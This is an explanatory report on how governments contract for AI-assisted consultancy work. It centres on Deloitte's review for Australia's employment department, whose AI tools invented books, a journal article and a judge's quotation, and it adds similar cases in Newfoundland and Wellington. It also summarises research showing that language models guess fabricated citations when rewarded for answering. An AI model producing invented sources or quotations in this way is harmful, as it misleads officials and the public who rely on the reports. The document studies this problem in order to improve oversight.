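# Procurement rules for AI-assisted work delivered to governments under contract

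## How do governments buy reports and advice, and where does AI come in?

Governments pay outside firms to write programme reviews, cost studies, audits and policy advice. Those firms now produce part of this work with generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request), mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Some of it has reached officials and the public citing sources that do not exist. The most famous example is a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Procurement rules for AI-assisted work are the tender questions, contract terms and delivery checks that governments use to try to prevent such errors, or to obtain a remedy when they occur. Most of these rules are additions to a kind of contract much older than AI, and they are hard to understand without knowing how that contract works.

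### How much governments buy

The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, reports 3,397 Australian federal consultancy contracts worth A$845.8 million in the 2024–25 financial year, and another 1,584 worth A$366.4 million between July and December 2025. Consultancy contracts make up under 1% of the value of all federal procurement. Both the briefing and *Consultancy Contracts*, a page on the government's tender website, AusTender, warn that the dollar figures are contract values at award, not spending during the year.

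Total spending on consultancies depends heavily on which contracts get that label. The Department of Finance counts a contract as a consultancy only if its main product is an "intellectual output" that helps with a decision and represents the firm's independent view. Nine large consulting firms won A$1.86 billion of federal contracts in 2024–25, but only A$229 million of that was labelled consultancy. The other contracts are left out of the consultancy total, even if they also produce a report.

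Management Consultancy Framework Four is the main British counterpart to the Australian arrangements described below. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, lists the framework's total value as £1.7 billion before VAT. The total is for the whole framework, not a single year.

The share of this work that involves AI is harder to establish. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), the Australian Government Solicitor, which gives agencies legal advice, said consultants were increasingly using AI to prepare reports and summarise information, but gave no percentage. The law firm Sparke Helmore told agencies in 2025 to assume that virtually every procurement will involve AI, whether or not they ask for it, and that every contractor uses it or soon will. This is a planning assumption, not a measurement, but it is sensible because officials usually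 cannot tell from a finished document how the firm wrote it.

### One report, from statement of work to final payment

Suppose an Australian department wants an independent review of a grants programme. It starts by writing a statement of work, the part of the contract that says what the firm must deliver, by when and to what standard. The review is the deliverable, which means the work the firm must hand over. The request template in the Department of Finance's *Panel Head Agreement* (2023) has separate fields for the description of the work, the deliverables and the milestones. At this stage, the department alone is responsible for quality. If it asks for "a review" without setting requirements for evidence and referencing, it can later hold the firm only to general standards.

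Under the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026), federal departments must buy this kind of advice through a panel, apart from a small allowance for outside purchases. A panel is a list of pre-approved suppliers who have signed common terms, known as a head agreement. Finance assessed each firm's capacity, recent experience and prices before admitting it. According to Finance's *Guide to Purchasing Services* (2026), that vetting covers the firm as a whole, and the buyer must specify any skills or qualifications a particular job needs.

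The department sends a request for quotation to several firms on the panel (for work under A$125,000, normally only to small and medium-sized ones). Interested firms reply with a bid, which typically sets out their understanding of the task, their people, their price and the professional standards they would apply. Each firm is responsible for the truth of its bid, and the department is responsible for choosing well among them. The Department of Finance has added clauses to the request and order forms in which the buyer states whether the firm may use AI. A firm that may use it has to describe how it proposes to do so. Finance also asks buyers to consider that excluding AI could make the work slower and more expensive.

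Once the department has chosen a firm, both sides sign a work order, which is the contract for one job under the head agreement. (On this panel, it is called an Order for Services.) The head agreement's terms apply to the order, and any wording in the order that reduces the firm's duties has no legal effect unless the head agreement allows the change or Finance has approved it in writing.

The firm then does the work largely out of the department's sight. This is deliberate, because the department is paying for an independent view. According to the Department of Finance, a consultant typically controls how the work proceeds and develops the output without the agency's direct supervision. The department that hired the firm may see a draft and discuss it with the firm before receiving the final version. During these weeks, the firm is responsible for quality. Under the Department of Finance's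 head agreement, it must work "with due skill and care", use suitably qualified people, and correct any errors that it, its staff or its subcontractors cause.

Most of the AI use relevant to this report happens at this stage. An analyst can ask a chatbot for literature on grants programmes and paste the answer into the draft, and the page will look the same as one based on a week of library research.

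After delivery, the government formally accepts that the deliverable meets the contract, which usually triggers payment. Contracts differ a good deal in how formal this acceptance is. An older British consultancy order, Contracts Finder's *Call Off Order Form*, allows payment only after satisfactory delivery of products agreed beforehand. A contract template from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees government technology buying, includes acceptance testing as an optional clause. The services and payment clauses in the 2023 head agreement contain no acceptance step, so a department that wants one would have to write it into the order, for instance as a condition of the last milestone.

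Whatever the wording, the department is responsible for checking the review at this point. Its officials know the programme and can judge whether the review answers the question they asked. Looking up each source in the footnotes is a separate, more tedious task, and the head agreement's service and payment clauses do not require anyone to do it.

The Department of Finance recommends tying payments to milestones, which lets the buying department hold back part of the fee until it receives the final version. The standard terms for federal departments allow 20 calendar days to pay a correct invoice, or five where both sides use electronic invoicing. After the last instalment, the department can no longer put pressure on the firm by withholding payment, which was the simplest way to do it, but it keeps its rights. The clause that requires the firm to correct errors sets no end date, and the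 firm must help with any later inquiry into its performance at no extra cost. Anything more the government can recover depends on the firm's warranties, which are its contractual promises about the standard of the work.

### Why a language model invents a reference

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text is likely to come next. It can produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two causes, one in each stage of training.

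In the first stage of training, the model learns whatever follows a pattern, such as spelling or the layout of a footnote. A person's birthday or the title of an obscure thesis follows no pattern, so the model can get it right only if it appeared in the training text, preferably often. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that, after this stage, the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

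Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests will get models that guess when they are unsure. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

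References are close to a worst case for AI because their form is very regular but their content is very arbitrary. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a technique for analysing customers. It cited a paper that doesn't exist, with the surnames of real researchers, a real journal, a title much like those of genuine papers, and correctly placed volume and page numbers. Niimi then checked 100 references in computer science and found that accuracy rose with how often the work had been cited. The model reproduced references to papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. A review of a grants programme is more likely to need an evaluation that few people have read than a paper cited that often.

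Whether a model produces false citations also depends on whether it is asked for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models on the same topics with and without such a request. The 3,030 answers produced without it contained no formal citations. When asked for references, every model produced some false citations, at rates that varied fivefold between models. This risk applies to consultancy because clients expect references, so somebody will ask for them.

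These experiments are limited because the models that Kalai and colleagues asked about the dissertation did not search the web, and Naser chose models that could write without looking anything up. A consultant with a newer tool that retrieves its sources should do better, although Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also applies to search-based systems. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still lists the reward for guessing among the causes of hallucination.

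People also misquote, misremember and occasionally make things up. The useful category for a government that has to rely on a report is therefore fabricated content, which means sources, quotations, facts or figures that do not exist or are false, whether or not AI produced them.

### Buying AI, working with AI, bidding with AI

AI can be involved in a government purchase in three ways. An agency may buy an AI system, such as a chatbot for its website. A contractor may use AI to produce ordinary work, such as a grants review. Or a bidder may use AI to write its tender. This is mainly a problem for the officials comparing bids, because there is no contract to breach yet.

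This report covers contractors who use AI to produce ordinary work. Much of this use is incidental, meaning the contractor chooses to use AI that is neither specified in the contract nor needed to fulfil it. The report discusses tenders only where they include questions about how the firm will do the job.

The distinction between buying AI systems and buying AI-assisted work is easy to lose, because much of what is called "AI procurement" concerns systems. The European Union's model clauses are an example. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission first published them in September 2023 and issued a non-binding revision on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The stricter of its two versions, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI*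 (2025), covers systems that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It requires the supplier to run a risk management system, govern the training data, build in automatic logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

In the grants review, the firm hands over a PDF in which one footnote cites a study that does not exist. The clauses define the "supplier" as whoever supplies the AI system, and "delivery" as the moment when the supplier reports that the system is ready for use. Even if the contract included these clauses, their duties would not apply, because the department has received no AI system.

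These provisions would not fit even if their definitions were stretched. The article on data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets behind the system, which a consultancy subscribing to a commercial chatbot does not have. The article on oversight seems more relevant because it mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of that tendency, and the consultancy did not design the system.

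The article on accuracy is the least useful to the department, though it looks the most relevant. It leaves the measures to an annex, which Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* found blank. Even a completed annex would measure the model's performance, when the department needs a promise about the document it receives. A model could answer 99 of every 100 test questions correctly, which would satisfy the contract, and still supply a false footnote.

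The lighter version for less risky systems still covers only AI systems, though it has 15 articles instead of 21 and drops the formal conformity assessment, according to a comparison published by the Oregon State Bar. The European Commission's buyers' group offered the clauses to public bodies that want to procure a system from an outside developer, and those buyers can reasonably ask about logs and training data.

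Australia took a different approach from the European revision. The model clauses that its Digital Transformation Agency published on 17 March 2025 have one section for custom-built AI systems and another for sellers who use AI while providing a service. The Australian Government Solicitor gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to prepare presentations and reports. The second section requires sellers to get the buyer's approval, check the accuracy of what the AI produces, and keep records of its use.

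## What went wrong with Deloitte's report for the Australian government?

Deloitte's report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which oversees Australia's services for unemployed people, was about the Targeted Compliance Framework. Since 2018, this largely automated system has penalised people on income support who miss appointments, job searches or other obligations. Someone who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit point. Penalties begin after five demerits in six months and two reviews of whether the person can meet the requirements. The first penalty costs a week's payment, and the third cancels the payment. The June version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a short companion to the main report, says the system suspended payments to about 195,000 people in the last three months of 2024.

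Two departments later released their correspondence with Deloitte under freedom-of-information law, which makes it possible to follow the case almost day by day.

### The review and its approved AI tools

On 23 December 2024, the employment department engaged Deloitte through the Management Advisory Services Panel, under a contract that CFO Dive, a trade publication, valued at about A$440,000. The work order asked for a Statement of Assurance on how the penalty system was operating and a Final Report with options for improving it. Deloitte had to read the system's code closely and compare it with the legislation and the department's policy.

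Deloitte discussed using generative AI for the review with the department, then wrote a proposal that set out the tools, risks and safeguards. After an internal assessment, the department approved a set of ChatGPT-based tools for analysing the code, under its own licence and inside its own cloud account. Deloitte described this arrangement in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The firm and its client therefore had a working procedure for agreeing on AI use, but Deloitte said the errors that made the report famous came from AI use that had not gone through that procedure.

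Deloitte dated the Statement 18 June 2025 and the Final Report 4 July. A few days before the Final Report was delivered, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and page-numbering errors but did not ask whether the sources existed. The department then published the report on its website, where people who knew the literature could read it.

### The errors

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He concluded at once that either AI had invented it or it was "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

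On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review, a business newspaper, sent the department and Deloitte a list of suspect references. Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded the list to Deloitte and asked for an explanation by the end of the day (Rishniw, 2025).

The list included two books attributed to Crawford, both supposedly published by the Federation Press in 2021. Crawford had confirmed that neither exists. Deloitte had cited one of them, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, in six footnotes of the Final Report, each time with a different page range. It had also cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams, giving a volume, issue and page numbers in a real law journal. These citations combine real names with invented titles, as does the false reference that Niimi got from GPT-4.1.

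The newspaper also objected to Deloitte's citation of Terry Carney, who writes on welfare law. In this case the article exists, but under another title. Deloitte cited it to support a recommendation to rebuild the penalty system's software in separate modules. According to the newspaper, however, Carney was criticising such systems and arguing against "excessive restricted conditionality", or too many strict conditions on receiving benefits.

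Five days later, the newspaper raised a more serious problem. Deloitte had misquoted *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on robo-debt, an earlier automated scheme for reclaiming supposed welfare overpayments. Its report quoted the judge, Justice Davies, as writing that "the burden rests on the decision-maker" to have evidence for a debt. It misspelled her name as "Davis" and attributed the words to paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's orders contain neither those words nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case, and cited paragraph 30 for a quotation from paragraph 9. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) included the newspaper's questions in the papers it released. The false quotation was worse than a wrong book title because Deloitte's task was to assess whether a welfare system followed the law,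 and it had invented a judge's statement of that law.

The department's later audit of the references found more errors, including a citation to non-existent sections of the social security Act (42UC to 42UO) and an article cited with its two authors' first names swapped. Some of the errors had already appeared in the June Statement, before the Final Report. Deloitte cited the same non-existent sections there and gave Crawford's non-existent book as one of two examples of the academic literature it had reviewed.

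### Deloitte's first explanation

At 4:24 pm on 22 August, about three hours after the department's first message, Deloitte asked the department to approve a draft press statement. The firm proposed to say that it stood by its findings, that the content of each article was accurate, and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". The department declined to approve the statement or comment on it.

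That evening, Deloitte wrote that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and did not affect the report's substance. The invented court quotation, which came to light five days later, proved this wrong.

Deloitte attached a list of corrected references to the letter. It replaced all six citations of *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* with a single chapter by Crawford and two colleagues from a book on automated government. The replacement gave no page numbers, although the false citations had given six page ranges. Deloitte also replaced a non-existent article on social security, attributed to Adams, with a real article by Adams on the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office and an article on regulation by other authors.

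These replacements are hard to accept as corrections. A researcher who garbled a real reference can find the passage in the original work, but Deloitte appears to have looked for real publications by the same people instead. It had them ready within about seven hours of the department's first call.

The firm corrected the title of the Carney article but defended citing it. It called the conflict "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided". It argued that Carney objects to inflexible, one-size-fits-all systems, and that modular software would leave room for human review and individual treatment. That is a reasonable case for modular software and may well be compatible with Carney's concerns, but Deloitte presented the point about modules as its own, not Carney's, so the footnote still did not support the recommendation.

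Deloitte closed the letter with an apology for "any inconvenience caused". It did not mention AI.

### Three uses of AI

On 2 September, Deloitte explained its use of AI to the Department of Finance, which wanted to know whether the affair was a "Significant Event" under the panel's terms. Deloitte thought it was not. The firm described the approved code analysis and disclosed two other uses of AI, both at the end of the review, just before it issued the deliverables.

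| Task | Tools | Had the employment department agreed? | Does the note on AI in the September report cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the penalty system's code | ChatGPT-based tools under the department's licence | Yes | Yes |
| Summarising the Amato case | MyAssist and ChatGPT | No | No |
| Completing and formatting citations | MyAssist and ChatGPT | No | No |

MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Deloitte did not specify whether MyAssist or ChatGPT handled each task, or which model produced which error. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and was well behind the best models by mid-2025. But the approved code tools also ran on GPT-4o, so the approved and unapproved uses differed mainly in the task and in whose system the software ran on.

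Deloitte called the two additional uses "publishing related tasks". Staff gave the tool their existing summary of the court case and asked it for a shorter one. They also gave it the full source list and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide.

This account explains some of the errors better than others. Formatting a citation should change only commas and italics. Completing a citation is riskier because the model has to supply missing facts, such as a year or page number, and Kalai and colleagues showed why models tend to guess in that situation. A model filling gaps could easily produce a wrong title for Carney's real article. It is harder to see why a model that had the complete list of real sources would invent a book and give six different page ranges for it. Shortening a summary also should not introduce a quotation that wasn't already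 there.

The July report also contains a clue that AI was used for more than formatting. In the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' record of the footnotes, two web addresses end in a website's name, followed by "+2" or "+10" and then the name again. ChatGPT's search function labels its sources this way, and the labels often remain when someone copies an answer into a document. If that is how they got there, somebody was using a chatbot to find material for the report. This is an inference from two footnotes. Deloitte's prompts could confirm or refute it, but they are not among the released papers.

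People were supposed to catch such errors. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that everyone on the team had training in the responsible use of AI, including the importance of checking all outputs against source materials. It said staff had reviewed the tools' output and corrected some errors but missed others.

### Who told whom about AI

In the same letter, Deloitte claimed to have advised the employment department of the "nature and cause of the errors". Deputy secretary Rishniw rejected this in a letter dated 8 September. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately and attributed the errors to "poorly transcribed citations and references", but had "at no point" told the department that generative AI was the cause. Rishniw asked the firm to correct in writing its statement to the Department of Finance.

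The evidence supports the employment department. Deloitte did not mention AI in the draft press statement or in the letter of 22 August, and on 12 September it withdrew its claim. *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, an HCAMag article for human resources managers, quotes the firm's second letter to Finance, in which Deloitte accepted that it had not told the employment department about AI "as we had previously understood to be the case". Deloitte's account, that the false statement was an internal misunderstanding, is possible because different people at the firm may have dealt with the two departments. But the firm made the statement in a formal letter about its standing as a government supplier.

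There are also two accounts of what Deloitte's own investigation found. On 5 October, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) cited an unnamed source who said that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and had reached no conclusion about incorrect use of AI tools. A month earlier, Deloitte had told Finance that an investigation had confirmed that generative AI tools produced the inaccurate citations. Both accounts could be true if the human error was a failure to check the tools' output, but the newspaper's account omitted the finding that AI had produced the citations.

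When the newspaper asked whether AI had caused the errors, a spokesman for the employment department declined to answer, although Rishniw had discussed Deloitte's explanation in writing four weeks earlier. The full story became public on 11 November, when Karp (2025) reported on the released correspondence in *Deloitte*.

### The repayment

In the letter of 8 September, Rishniw also asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax. Rishniw gave two grounds. The first was that the department had made that payment for a Final Report that met professional quality standards, and the report had not met them. The second was that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its internal policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw did not cite any contract term that required Deloitte to reveal or seek approval for its use of AI, so the department's case on disclosure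 relied on the firm's own policy.

Deloitte repaid about 22% of the contract's value. The department at first refused to reveal the amount. The Department of Finance disclosed it when Senator Barbara Pocock asked at a Senate hearing, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from her party, the Australian Greens.

### The corrected report and its note on AI

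Deloitte sent corrected versions of both deliverables on 26 September, after a review directed by its chief risk officer. The changes listed in its covering letter were new citations, a revised summary of the Amato case, and edits for grammar and structure. According to HCAMag, the firm told officials it had used no AI in this review.

Deloitte also added a note on AI to the methodology of the Final Report. The note covers only the approved code analysis, and Deloitte did not use it to disclose MyAssist, the summary of the court case or the work on citations. Tadros and Karp quote the note as referring to a GPT-4o tool chain "licensed by DEWR and hosted on DEWR's Azure tenancy" (DEWR is the employment department and Azure is a Microsoft cloud service). HCAMag also found that the corrected report referred only to this tool chain. In the covering letter, Deloitte described the addition as a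 record of the "agreed use" of AI in the technical part of the review.

In the September version of the companion document, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte said it had corrected citations and reference list entries "which contained errors", but didn't give a cause there either. Someone who read only the published documents would learn about the AI use that the department had approved, but not about the AI use that Deloitte had linked to the false citations.

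Much of the press coverage did not make this distinction clear. Paoli described the fabricated quotation and references alongside the revised report's disclosure that Azure OpenAI was used "in its creation", but did not explain that the disclosure was about code. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that Deloitte had "issued a confession". Rudge was right that AI had produced false references, but the evidence is in Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance, which was not yet public. The published note belatedly recorded a use of AI that the department had known about and agreed to.

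The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected report on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. Its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), described the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found that the corrected version removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list.

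On 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department's secretary, Natalie James. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), Gorton accepted that the report had fallen short of the firm's standards and that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not mention AI. Five days earlier, James had told senators that Deloitte had failed to apologise. She later corrected this evidence, saying the firm had apologised on 22 August, but only for the inconvenience, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article.

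### Do the findings still stand?

Deloitte has maintained from the start that the errors do not affect its findings. The department agreed, and its spokesman said in October that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations, because "the core analysis was done by an AI" using a method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed. This argument conflates the code analysis with the false citations. Deloitte had disclosed the code analysis to its client, though not to readers of the July report. The released correspondence contains no evidence that the approved tools misread the code, but also no test of their accuracy, so outsiders have to take that part of the review on trust.

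Rudge's objection to the replacement references is stronger. HCAMag reports his complaint that the new version replaced single invented sources with as many as eight real ones. If Deloitte had based a claim on a particular work, the corrected footnote should have cited that work. Citing several new sources instead suggests that Deloitte made the claim first and looked for support afterward.

In the June version of the Statement, Deloitte illustrated its review of the academic literature with two works, including Crawford's non-existent book. In the September version, it listed nine works in the same footnote. Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that two academics whose work Deloitte cited in the corrected Final Report doubted its relevance, and that the corrected version contained new citation errors.

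When consultants know something from practice and look for a reference afterwards, the footnote gives a false impression of where the claim came from. A defender of the report could reply that experienced consultants often work this way. The claim may be true, but the reader is relying on the firm's word for it.

How much this matters depends on the finding. The review's most important conclusion was that Deloitte could not give an assurance that the penalty system operated lawfully, according to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* by the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy group. Deloitte also found poor documentation and undetected defects in the software. Findings like these depend mainly on code, internal records and interviews with officials, so they would still be supported without the academic footnotes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who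 investigates complaints about federal agencies, provided some independent support the same month by finding that payment cancellations under the framework were unlawful, as Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review* notes.

The comparison with other countries is more open to doubt. Deloitte ranked Australia's system behind those of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden in all six categories it examined, and InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reported the ranking. A consultant reviewing an Australian computer system has to rely mostly on published work for information about Sweden, and one of the July report's sources on Sweden was an article that the department could not find. The passages on administrative law are also doubtful because they relied repeatedly on Crawford's non-existent books and on the Amato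 case. The assurance that nothing of substance changed is not enough for these parts, and someone would have to check each claim against its new source.

Deloitte broadened its disclaimer of accuracy in the corrected Statement. In June, the disclaimer covered information that the department had supplied. In September, Deloitte extended it to the sources that "help inform our perspectives", and added that it had not tried to independently verify the academic and other literature unless it said otherwise. The firm made this change in a document it was reissuing because the June version had cited works that did not exist. The new wording may mean only that Deloitte does not vouch for other people's research, which is a normal reservation.

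The corrections also left at least one wrong figure in place. In both versions of the Statement, Deloitte reported that the system suspended the payments of about 194,670 people in the last quarter of 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". Deloitte had divided the quarterly total by four instead of three, and the correct average is about 64,890. The monthly figure for demerits contains the same mistake. There is no evidence that AI caused the error. Checking the arithmetic would have revealed it, but a review that concentrated on the references would not.

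On 3 February 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the September report with another version, explaining in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) only that the update was "to address identified corrections".

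## Have other governments received false content from contractors?

At least two have, both from Deloitte. A Canadian province received citations to invented research papers, and a New Zealand city received wrong staff numbers. Deloitte has acknowledged using AI on some of the Canadian citations, but nobody has shown that AI caused the errors in New Zealand. In a third case, a US tribunal punished a builder for altered financial papers, and the press linked the alterations to AI on slight evidence.

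### Newfoundland and Labrador's health workforce plan

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page plan by Deloitte for its health service, which was short of nurses and doctors. The plan covered virtual care, incentives to keep staff, and the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on health workers. The province paid just under C$1.6 million in eight instalments, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. That is roughly four times the price of the Australian review.

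The Independent, a news outlet that covers the province, published an investigation of the plan on 22 November. It found that Deloitte had cited made-up academic papers and used them to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte had also credited real researchers with papers they had not written, and named co-authors who said they had never worked together. One of the researchers was Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing at Dalhousie University, who had worked with only three of the six co-authors listed with her. The false citations in Australia also combined real names with invented titles.

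The Canadian plan came out about three months before anyone questioned the Australian report, so Deloitte Canada could not have learned from that scandal when it delivered the work, but it could have by the time it responded. Within three days of the investigation, it told Paoli that AI "was selectively used to support a small number of research citations" and that it had not used AI to write the report. Deloitte's first letter to its Australian client had not mentioned AI.

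Deloitte Canada did not explain what "support" meant. Its staff could have used a tool to find papers, complete partial references or only format finished ones.

The firm also stood by its recommendations and said correcting the citations would not affect its findings. This is hard to accept for the passages on cost-effectiveness. Such an analysis compares what a measure costs with what it achieves, for example the price of a retention bonus with the number of nurses who stay because of it. The province can look up what it spends on bonuses, but an estimate of their effect often has to come from published studies. If Deloitte took an estimate from a paper that does not exist, the conclusion has no support until someone finds a real study with a similar result. If the estimate came from somewhere else, the footnote gave the wrong source.

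The province was slow to respond publicly. A new government had taken office a few weeks earlier and had to deal with errors in a plan delivered to its predecessor. Neither the new premier's office nor the health department immediately answered Paoli's questions, and the uncorrected plan was still on the government's website two days after the investigation appeared. By late November, nobody had announced a refund. The province had apparently paid all eight instalments by then, so it could not withhold part of the fee.

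Nine months later, Brake (2026) reported in The Independent, in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, that a public watchdog had concluded it could not investigate the matter. Internal emails also showed that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to the original investigation. The government needed some contact with Deloitte, because only the firm knew how its staff had produced the citations. But as a customer with a possible claim against Deloitte, the province also had reason to write its own account. The Australian employment department was more careful when it declined to approve or comment on Deloitte's draft press statement.

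### Wellington City Council's staffing review

Matt Prosser, then the new chief executive of Wellington City Council, commissioned Deloitte in August 2025 to review the council's processes and look for savings. The work cost NZ$435,000. The council released the result, *Future Fit Pōneke*, on 25 November, three days after the Canadian investigation. (Pōneke is a Māori name for Wellington.)

Deloitte's most quoted finding was that the council had 330 more staff than it should. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), this number was based on a benchmark of full-time employees per 1,000 households. Removing those positions would cut the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of NZ$33.9 million. Deloitte thought the council could save up to NZ$79 million over three years if it also improved its purchasing and contract management.

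The council later set out several errors in a paper for a meeting in late August 2026, which Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reported:

- Deloitte had double-counted current employees and vacant roles.
- It had relied on employment data that was three years old and came from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group that campaigns for lower public spending.
- It had assumed that any role with "project" in the title duplicated another job.
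- It had counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and so overstated the council's staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million.

Each role that Deloitte counted twice added one to the apparent surplus, because the benchmark for how many staff the council should have is based on its households and the councils used for comparison, not on its own payroll. The council's paper called the assumptions behind the figure of 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate figure, which still did not allow for other assumptions that might be wrong.

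The correction reduces the surplus by 46 positions, or about 14%, to 284. That is still large, so the known errors weaken Deloitte's conclusion but do not reverse it. The salary error affects the estimated savings of NZ$33.9 million, which work out to about NZ$103,000 for each position removed. That amount is too high if Deloitte priced part-time workers as full-time ones. The NZ$21.5 million error is in the total staffing bill, so subtracting it from the estimated savings would not correct them.

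The Public Service Association (PSA), the council workers' union, had already objected to the benchmark when the review came out, arguing that Wellington provides services many other councils do not, such as social housing, and serves an extra 22,000 people who come into the city each day. Competent analysts can disagree about that question of method, but counting the same role twice is an error whether or not AI was involved.

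After the council's paper, the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview on 1 September 2026 that "large chunks" of the review were "written by AI". He did not say which parts, or how he knew. When Wong asked for more, Little's office pointed to the council's paper, but the findings Wong quotes from it are about counting and salaries, not authorship.

Deloitte's only published comment on AI came a week before the mayor's interview. A spokesperson said the firm used "AI-enabled tools where appropriate" across its work, that a human had to sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions, and that Deloitte was satisfied with the conclusions of the review. The spokesperson was describing the firm's general practice and did not confirm or deny that staff used AI on this job.

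Six days after the interview, the union treated the allegation as established. PSA's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), a press release about the net loss of 47 jobs, complained of money spent on "an AI-penned report". Little's claim may be right, and Deloitte could settle the matter by disclosing how its staff wrote the review. But the arithmetic errors are not evidence for the claim, because analysts counted vacancies twice in spreadsheets long before language models existed. A language model might well treat two jobs as duplicates because both titles contain "project", but so might a consultant searching for that word.

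According to News Wire's article on the mayor's allegation (2026), which the site labels as written by AI, nobody has pointed to invented sources in the Wellington review, unlike in the Australian case. Checking the footnotes would therefore have missed the known problems. The council could have found the double counting by comparing Deloitte's staff numbers with its own payroll, which is much easier than tracing academic literature. But the council's paper setting out the errors came nine months after the review's release.

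Deloitte had also included a disclaimer, which according to the union said that the review's assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025) quotes Prosser calling the review a "diagnostic snapshot" when he released it, and saying the council now had to test the views in it. Deloitte and the council therefore both presented the review as provisional, although the council had paid for it to find savings and Deloitte had given its estimates to the nearest NZ$100,000.

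A disclaimer like this makes a remedy harder to obtain, because the firm can reply that it told the client to check. But it doesn't excuse every error. A warning that assumptions need validation most naturally covers matters of judgement, such as which councils to compare with Wellington, and a reader would not expect it to cover counting the same job twice. Deloitte's protection depends on the contract, which neither side has published. News Wire reported that, by 3 September, neither Little nor Prosser had said whether the council would seek any money back.

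The council may also be poorly placed to pursue a claim. Deloitte found that only 20% of its contracts were under its central management system, and that the council often rolled contracts over or awarded them directly based on past performance. Little, who called most of the review a waste of time, thought this part was useful.

### The Veterans Affairs payment dispute

The American case began when the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former members of the US armed forces, terminated a building contract with Venergy, a construction management company. Venergy appealed in October 2023 to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal that hears disputes between federal agencies and their contractors. Venergy later claimed about US$4.23 million from the department, which it accused of delaying the work. The department rejected the claim and demanded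 about US$1.84 million from Venergy for missing the deadline.

During discovery, when each side hands over evidence to the other, Venergy produced audited financial statements. The department's expert on construction damages could not reconcile them with information the department already had. The department alleged that someone had used electronic white boxes to cover parts of the statements for 2020, 2022 and 2023, including schedules of the company's completed and ongoing contracts. Venergy called the allegations inaccurate and produced clean copies in February 2026.

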